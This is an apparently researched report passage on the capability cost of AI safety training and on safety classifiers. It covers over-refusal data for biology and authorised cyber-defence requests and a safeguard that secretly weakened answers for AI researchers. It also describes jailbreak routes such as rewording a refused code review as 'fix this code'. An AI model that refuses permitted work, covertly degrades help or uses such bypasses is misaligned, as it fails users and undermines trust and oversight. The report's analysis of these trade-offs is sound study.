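Where the two already agree, almost nothing changes. After training, the model works without the added instruction. The method depends on an instruction that makes the frozen copy safer, so Fu and colleagues tested 30 wordings and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

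OPSA was compared with ThinkSafe, which uses supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The comparison is useful because neither method relies on another model's answers. Each reasoning score is an average across five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Reasoning before | After ThinkSafe | After OPSA | Harmless prompts refused, before and after OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
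| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 | 0.2%, 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 | 0.0%, 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 | 0.5%, 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 | 0.5%, 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 | 0.5%, 8.1% |

The largest loss left after OPSA is 3.74 points, on the smallest model. The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B comes entirely from programming, and its GPQA score fell from 58.8 to 56.6. The last column, which covers one of two sets of harmless prompts, is more worrying. Qwen3-1.7B kept its reasoning ability but started refusing a fifth of these prompts, and the alignment tax doesn't count those refusals.

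### Forgetting

Safety training can also damage skills that share parameters with the behaviour it is meant to change. Let g be the gradient of the model's error on general tasks, which is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and let h be the gradient of its error on safety examples. A safety training step moves the parameters by −ηh, where η is a small positive number. This changes the general error by approximately −η(g · h), so the general error rises when g · h is negative.

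Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of its general error and safety error are g = (1, 0) and h = (−2, 3). With learning rate η, the safety step is η(2, −3), which lowers the safety error by 13η but raises the general error by 2η. If we remove the part of the step that lies along g, the step becomes η(0, −3), which leaves the general error unchanged and lowers the safety error by 9η. Protecting the general skill therefore reduces the safety progress from that step by about a third.

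Sun and colleagues' method for preserving general skills, described earlier, uses this kind of projection. On Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered the score for following instructions from 64.33 to 51.94, while projection kept it at 63.96. Even with projection, resistance to misleading wording fell from 77.55 to 72.35, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.50 to 70.64, slightly lower than without projection. On Llama3.1-8B, instruction-following still dropped by almost ten points. Sun and colleagues say that such interference is only one cause of the lost ability, alongside poor data and poorly calibrated refusals.

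Null-space constrained policy optimisation protects what each layer of the model does. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that many layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, W. They run the model on 1,000 general problems and collect the inputs that reach a layer in a matrix K. If safety training changes W by an amount Δ for which ΔK = 0, then

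(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer produces exactly the same output on those problems as before. Changes of this kind form what mathematicians call the null space of K. At each step, the method works out the change that would most improve safety and keeps only the part inside the null space.

In practice the model uses almost every direction at least a little, so Niu and colleagues treat the least used ones as if they were unused. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it applies only to problems that resemble the sample.

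Safety training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 13.83 to 0.50 percent, and none of the seven general scores fell by more than 0.04 points. On Llama3-8B, harmful answers fell from 7.50 to 0.18 percent, and the worst general loss was 2.92 points, on a test of following instructions. Some trade-off remains. Using more general problems preserved ability better but made the model less safe, because the larger sample leaves fewer free directions in which to train.

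Both models rarely gave harmful answers at the start, so these figures measure how much ability a fairly safe model loses when it is made safer. Training an unsafe model to be safe could reduce its ability more.

### When training for reasoning erodes safety

Capability training can also undo safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the prompts. After reasoning training, the figures for the three models were 60.4, 50.7 and 29.5 percent. The more a model had improved on GPQA, the more often it gave harmful answers. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that gains in ability reduce safety.

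*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, attributes the erosion to supervised fine-tuning and examines an alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving too far from where it started.

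Their theoretical argument treats each prompt as having a set of possible lines of response. Each line r has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and a probability s(r) of being safe. The best policy under these rules multiplies the original probability of each line by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Average safety therefore changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

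where Cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average, both taken under the original model. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This is plausible for a request to make a poison, since no answer to it would earn a reward for correct mathematics. If they are related, Cho and colleagues can only give an upper limit on the change, and that limit can exceed 1, which is the whole range of s. The reassuring result therefore depends on the two being unrelated.

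On average across five sets of harmful prompts, models trained with verifiable rewards gave harmful answers 3.2 percentage points less often than before training, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning gave them 24.75 points more often. The contrast looks weaker among the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when they are tested on the largest set of harmful prompts.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | Harmful answers |
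|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9% |
| Verifiable rewards | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning (s1.1-32B) | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning (OpenThinker-32B) | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5% |

The model trained with rewards improved on AIME24 by the equivalent of one problem in 30. Since it had hardly changed, it is not very surprising that it stayed fairly safe, but it still gave harmful answers to these prompts more often than before. Verifiable rewards produced large gains elsewhere. For example, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6 to 80.2 on MATH500, but that model was already unsafe, with harmful answers to 62.6 percent of the same prompts before the training. The study has no clear case of a safe model that became much better at reasoning without becoming less safe.

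Of the two fine-tuned models, OpenThinker-32B scored higher on both mathematics tests and gave harmful answers about half as often as s1.1-32B. So fine-tuning that produces better reasoning doesn't necessarily do more damage to safety.

### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered out text about dual-use biology and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models knew much less about biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. This is attractive for open-weight models, because teaching a model a missing subject takes more work than training away its refusals.

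The formula for the alignment tax is a poor guide here because a general test suite contains few questions about dangerous biology, so a model can lose most of the subject while its score barely changes. This loss affects legitimate experts, such as a vaccine researcher who needs to know how a pathogen spreads. A developer can remove a filter on a model's answers for such a person, and Anthropic has released one model under two levels of safeguards, but removing a filter doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired. A model trained on filtered data can still use information it is given, so the researcher can supply the relevant papers with the question, but an attacker who has the papers can do the same.

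In a later study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues, including O'Brien, removed most discussion of AI from the main training data because they suspected that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AI systems that misbehave. The removed text made up 9.3 percent of the data, and they replaced it with repeats of other documents. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49 to 48 percent, with the largest drop, from 33 to 28 percent, on a test of handling individual letters. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 percent of the time in multiple-choice scenarios about matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown, compared with 45 percent for the unfiltered model.

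Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1 percent of the training text. Misaligned choices fell to 9 percent. They suggest the filtered model had less to learn from because it had rarely read about an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

The added documents lowered the general average to between 45 and 47 percent, depending on when in training they appeared. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but some individual losses are fairly large. The MMLU score fell from 53 to 47 percent when the documents were added only late in training, and the score on an easy science test fell from 85 to 74 percent when they were included throughout. Each version took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, so the team trained each one only once and can't say how much of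 these differences is due to chance.

### Larger models and commercial training

Most of these experiments used open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The main exception is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it with rewards for both safe reasoning and correct answers to ordinary problems. Whenever a safety step conflicted with reasoning, they removed the conflicting part. The model's MMLU score fell 1.34 points, from 86.63 to 85.29. They compared models of that size on only one general test, so their results don't show whether its mathematics or programming changed.

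Smaller models were tested more widely, and their average scores on general tests barely changed. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.68 points. But when its training included no harmless prompts, that model refused 47.67 percent of the harmless prompts in three tests, compared with 4.67 percent for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.33 percent. The 0.68-point loss was probably measured on the version trained without harmless prompts, because the safety scores reported with the two results match exactly.

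The evidence is mixed on whether the tax shrinks as models grow. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with the original DirectRefusal examples, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 71.2 points on MATH500, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost 18.2. On GPQA, the larger model lost more, dropping 24.7 points compared with 14.1 for the smaller one.

None of these studies measured the tax on the strongest closed models. Their developers could reveal it by publishing general scores and refusal rates from before and after safety training. For now, the academic results are an uncertain guide, because commercial training may work differently. Huang and colleagues added refusals by supervised fine-tuning after the reasoning training had finished, and they warn that their findings may not hold for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes a late stage of reinforcement learning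 that aims to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, which gives the model much less opportunity to forget one while learning another.

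## How does a safety filter decide, and whom does it block by mistake?

A safety classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, so the people who lose out are those whose legitimate requests it blocks. Their number depends partly on the classifier's accuracy, but at least as much on how rare harmful requests are and how cautious the developer wants to be.

### From a request to a block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained a pair of classifiers to guard a Claude model. The team started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content included methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The team then had these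 examples translated, paraphrased and disguised, and trained the classifiers on the results.

A request to the guarded model goes through these steps:

1. The input classifier reads the whole request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model never answers.
2. Otherwise the model starts writing. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful.
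3. If that estimate crosses its own threshold, the system cuts the answer off at that point. If it never does, the user gets the full answer.

One high estimate is enough to stop an answer, so a long answer gives the output classifier more chances to make a mistake.

The AI company decides separately what happens after a block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company's apps pass a blocked request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. A program that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal and the reason for it, unless the program's developer has set up a fallback.

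A user can also trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the cybersecurity filter on the later Claude Opus 5 checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A single document in a folder could therefore interrupt an ordinary task.

### When is a block worth it?

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Let H be the harm that a block averts if the request is harmful, and C the cost of a block if the request is legitimate. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is better when

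pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(H + C).

If allowing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block requests that are more than 50 percent likely to be harmful. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the developer should block a request even if it is 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. So blocking a request that was probably harmless doesn't show that the filter malfunctioned.

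H includes only the harm that the block prevents. If the model gives an attacker almost no uplift, H is close to zero, so the threshold approaches 100 percent and hardly any block is worthwhile.

Fallback lowers C, because a legitimate user loses only the difference between the two models, but it also lowers H, because an attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model can give. Suppose fallback cuts C by 80 percent and the weaker model is no use to an attacker. With the numbers above, the threshold drops from 0.1 to 0.02 percent, so a good fallback justifies more blocking. This holds only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill, which is why Anthropic sends Fable 5's blocked biology questions to a model with less biological ability.

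Nobody knows H very precisely, and a classifier's score may not be an accurate probability. Sharma and colleagues therefore set three limits on wrongful refusals, tried many pairs of thresholds, and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to wrongful refusals in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. It could wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of WildChat's single questions, and add at most 5 percentage points to wrongful refusals on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful. Setting such limits implicitly puts a value on H and C.

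### Rare harm, frequent mistakes

Even an accurate filter will block mostly innocent people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and the filter catches 99 percent of them.

| | Filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests | Filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 |
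| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1% | 9% |

The filter in the middle column blocks about 101 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Catching every harmful request would stop only one more, while reducing wrongful blocks to 0.1 percent of legitimate requests would let about 9,000 more of them through.

The first filter is better than no filter if H is more than 101 times C, and the second is better than no filter if H is more than about 10 times C. A filter that is worth having overall can still make thousands of unjustified blocks, on requests that are far below the threshold and that a better classifier would let through.

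### Making a filter cheaper and more precise

An early prototype of Anthropic's safety filter refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The improved version, which covered chemical weapons, stopped 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

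The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The refusal rate also depended on the breadth of the forbidden list. Using the same method, it was about 1.74 percent when the list also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a way to avoid running a computationally heavy classifier on every request. As the guarded model writes, it computes many internal values, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these values into a harm score with almost no extra computation. In the final system, a probe scores all traffic, and only what looks suspicious goes to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent.

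In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system recorded what it would have blocked but didn't block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. Out of a million requests, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Because the second check clears most of what the probe flags, the probe can be wrong about nearly everything it flags without the user noticing.

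To prevent false alarms from single words, training averages the probe's raw score over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25. The formula that converts scores to probabilities, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns that average into about a 4 percent chance of being harmful. The +8 token alone would get 99.97 percent.

Each training conversation also has only one label, even though a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for scoring the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

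The table compares the stages of this work, with compute given relative to the previous generation. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
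| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version adds a little under 1 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the previous generation added roughly a quarter, as the 2025 system did. It also beats the previous generation on both other measures, so the improvement involved no trade-off. There may be a small trade-off between the last two rows, since the probe made the system about eight times cheaper but refusals rose slightly.

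It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate in the row above, that many attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time, so the lower count could be due to chance.

### Blocking on purpose

Fable 5 blocks much more than this. When Anthropic launched this safeguarded version of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions wrongly interrupted can be no higher.

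A rate per session also can't be compared directly with a rate per request. If a session contained 20 requests, and each had an independent 0.25 percent chance of triggering the filter, about 4.9 percent of sessions would trigger it at least once. The 0.25 percent rate per request would still be five times the earlier system's 0.05 percent refusal rate.

One reason for the difference is that Fable 5's classifiers look for a much wider range of requests. These include requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The other reason is a "safety margin". Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

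For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the four categories that the classifiers should tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
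| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The margin covers much of the third category and part of the fourth. With it, the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that shifts the boundary slightly may unlock only the requests in the margin, which are not very dangerous.

Enlarging the margin means flagging more harmless requests. Before restoring Fable 5 on 1 July after a suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a reported technique for bypassing the safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

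### Whom the launch version blocked

The average is under 5 percent, but the rate varies widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Accuracy was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56 percent when each block counted as a failure. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the test in Fable 5's place. For users who ask such questions, this fallback avoided most of the loss of accuracy that refusals would have caused.

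A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
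| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test shows that the filter blocked ordinary biology coursework at a very high rate, but it is too small to show that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the true rates were equal, all four unblocked questions would still fall in virology about one time in 20.

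The result for computer security seems to contradict Vals AI's, but the questions were different. MMLU's questions test knowledge of security, and a filter designed to stop hacking is unlikely to block them. There were also only 15 questions, so the true rate of blocking could have been well above zero.

### Why nearly all biology was off limits

Anthropic knew this would happen. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and it was no longer confident that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

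In terms of the threshold rule, Anthropic thought H could be catastrophic and did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate the dangerous questions from the rest. It could have delayed the model while it built a better classifier, which it says would have taken weeks or months. For programmers, a broad biology filter was clearly better than a delay. Biologists would have gone without Fable 5's help in their field either way, so the filter left them little worse off than waiting would have, provided that launching early didn't slow work on the better classifier.

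Anthropic released the better classifier on 7 August. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers when they ask about lab results or symptoms or want help learning biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

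If the new classifier catches everything harmful or dual-use that the launch version caught, and people ask the same questions, then about 85 percent of the original fallbacks were on questions that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer.

### Fewer blocks, or a better filter?

A developer can always reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but this lets more harmful requests through. If a higher threshold cut the earlier filter's wrongful blocks from 9,999 to 1,500 but raised its misses from one to 20, the developer could truthfully announce an 85 percent cut in false positives. Avoiding 8,499 wrongful blocks at the expense of 19 more misses is an improvement only if H is less than about 450 times C, and H would surely be higher than that for a biological weapon.

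A cut in false positives therefore shows that a filter has improved only if false negatives haven't risen. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier in the biology update would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

The next cut in interventions came in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. The rule change helps users as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it isn't evidence that the classifier became more accurate. Because the 60 percent figure is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, some of the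 reduction may also come from reversing the extra strictness added before July.

Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, but that the classifier produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. If so, the classifier probably also became more accurate. It still triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

Fable 5.2 came out in November. In early tests, it blocked 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

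Anthropic says the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. For 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is useful evidence, but "critical" is the top of Anthropic's five-level scale, so the finding doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. The tests also measured whether determined attackers could defeat the filter, not what share of ordinary harmful requests it misses.

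The most direct way to check whether the fall in false positives has weakened the filter would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish how many each one missed. Roughly half of this comparison exists, from a test of Fable 5 at launch. An outside tester found that the model complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Repeating that test after each update would show any change. A developer may not want to publish misses by topic, since that would show attackers where to look, but an overall rate would reveal much less.

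### Visible and hidden safeguards

When Fable 5 was launched, one of its safeguards made the model's help less effective, without telling the user, if the system identified a request as aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, and AI researchers objected strongly when they found it.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed the company to launch quickly "with very few false positives".

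The case for not telling users when a filter blocks a request is sound but limited. Someone who sees a block can reword the request until it passes, and each attempt reveals something about where the boundary lies. To make this harder, the developer also has to block requests near the boundary, many of which are harmless. If blocks are hidden, an attacker doesn't know whether to try again, so the developer can block fewer of those nearby requests.

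But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive more harmful, even if it makes them rarer. A researcher who sees a block can reword the question or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it, or conclude that an idea doesn't work when the code was at fault. People whose requests the filter never touched are also affected, because they can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the safeguard. This added harm raises C in the threshold rule, so the developer should block less often.

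Secrecy also gives limited protection against a capable attacker. A company building a rival model can test whether the code it receives runs well, or give the same task to another system. People without the time or skill to check are the most likely to be misled.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. According to its system card, the safeguard targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines, and designing AI chips, to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate protection. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security and its terms of service, which ban building competing systems.

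Willison would prefer to see the whole category of refusals dropped. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim is to slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier development and let everyone else have access. Making the blocks visible doesn't answer either objection, but it lets outsiders count the blocks. The anonymous test found the blocked biology questions by recording error messages, which a hidden safeguard wouldn't have produced.

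## What do safeguards cost people who defend computer systems?

Safeguards against hacking can slow defenders down and deny them help, because much of their work involves the same code, tools and commands as an attack. There is good evidence that models refuse some of this work. It is harder to show that the refusals leave computer systems less secure, and most people who claim they do are inferring it.

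### Why defence looks like attack

After a break-in, defenders read the intruder's malicious code, work out which vulnerability it exploited and search their logs for its commands. At other times, they scan their own networks for openings and test for weak passwords. Attackers do all of these things too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how a "persistence mechanism" lets malicious software survive a restart. The same answer can help a defender remove the software or an attacker install it.

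Some requests would make a person hesitate too. In a student competition, someone asked a model for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds, to train "our cyber athletes". The request was legitimate, but the same program would find badly protected accounts on any network, and a model given only the request can't check whose network it is. A safeguard based only on the text of a request will therefore block some defenders or help some attackers, and developers who fear a serious attack choose to block more.

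### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers authorised to break in, so everyone who wrote a prompt had a legitimate reason to ask. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the request or gave only vague advice.

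| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
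| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary consisted of 11 terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused prompts containing any of these terms 2.72 times as often as other prompts. But the percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of them, and that these prompts accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so a student who avoided all 11 terms would still have faced most of the refusals.

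A prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than its attack vocabulary and signs of authorisation did. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals and measured how often each one ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only those two features scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827. So the models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, which is more sophisticated than checking for banned words but still blocks requests from defenders.

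Students who mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending "blue team" got more refusals, even though these statements indicated that their work was authorised. Models refused half of the prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, although the figures imply there were only about ten. Campbell and colleagues suggest that claiming authorisation may mark the task as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate the claim with jailbreak attempts, where it is common.

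Distrusting claims of authorisation could be reasonable. If 10 percent of defenders and 30 percent of attackers say they are authorised, the claim triples the odds that the sender is an attacker, and a cautious model should refuse more often when a request includes it. Defenders would be better served by a proof of authorisation that attackers can't simply type, which verification programmes try to provide.

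Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, writes that models seemed somewhat more willing to respond when the prompt described something as already broken or compromised. This effect disappeared when the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

### How reliable are the figures?

The study detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". Its list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might contain. This may have raised the measured refusal rate, particularly for malware analysis and for prompts with attack vocabulary.

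Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The phrase search had flagged half of them as refusals, but the researchers judged only 35 percent to be refusals. Given the reported 80 percent agreement, about 35 of the 100 flagged answers weren't refusals and about five of the 100 unflagged ones were. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds. That isn't certain, because unflagged answers made up a far larger share of the full data than of this sample. If the same error rates held there, the mistakes would roughly cancel out and the true overall rate would still be about 12 percent. Comparisons between kinds of prompt would remain doubtful, since the errors may not be spread evenly among them.

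The very high refusal rates for some tasks probably come from a small number of prompts. Knowing the task barely helped to predict a refusal (it scored 0.569, where guessing scores 0.5). It would probably have helped more if tasks with refusal rates of 34 or 44 percent made up a large part of the data.

The evidence that claims of authorisation cause refusals is also weaker than it looks. When the researchers removed the claims from the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, a change of about ten prompts. But they appear to have rewritten and resent only the prompts that the models had refused. If so, the rate could hardly have risen, and the models might have answered some of those prompts on a second attempt without any rewriting. Resending the original prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

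The study also looked only at single prompts and single answers. Someone whose request fails can often reword it, explain the situation or split up the task, so the share of tasks that a defender can't finish should be lower than the share of prompts refused. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defenders. If an agent had to analyse malware and then harden a system, and every refusal was final, the rates above would let it complete both steps only

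0.657 × 0.562 = 0.37,

or 37 percent, of the time. But refusals needn't be final for agents either, since a developer can program one to retry or to switch to another model.

### Complaints about newer models

All three models date from 2024. Since then, developers have added separate classifiers and tightened the restrictions on their strongest models, so the overall rate and the ranking of the tasks may no longer hold in 2026. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from individual users.

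*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes how Claude Code blocked its author, a security researcher, when he asked for help finding interesting patterns in the configuration options of Git, a common programming tool. Complaints grew when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. SC Media reports that security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said publicly that it blocked harmless work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to the weaker Opus 4.8.

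Whether a model helps a defender can depend on how the request is worded. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known and deliberately planted flaws and asked it to "review the code for security issues". It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through a multistep, manual process, turned the results into scripts that tested the patches. The US government had treated this technique as a jailbreak and restricted the model's distribution in June. Moussouris argues that fixing security flaws is one of the most useful things a coding model can do. The refusal deprived an honest reviewer of some help, while anyone who thought of the second wording could get much of the same information.

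These reports show that 2026 models blocked ordinary defensive work, but not how often, because people whose requests are blocked have more reason to post about it than people who get an answer. The reports also describe different losses. Helton got no help at first, while Lee got an answer from a weaker model. A repeat of the competition study today should count fallback answers separately and grade how useful they are.

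The rules also keep changing. The security company MindFort says Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities and triggers its classifiers far less often than Fable 5 does. Attacking a network to test it, a routine job for many security firms, remained blocked.

### The Hugging Face break-in

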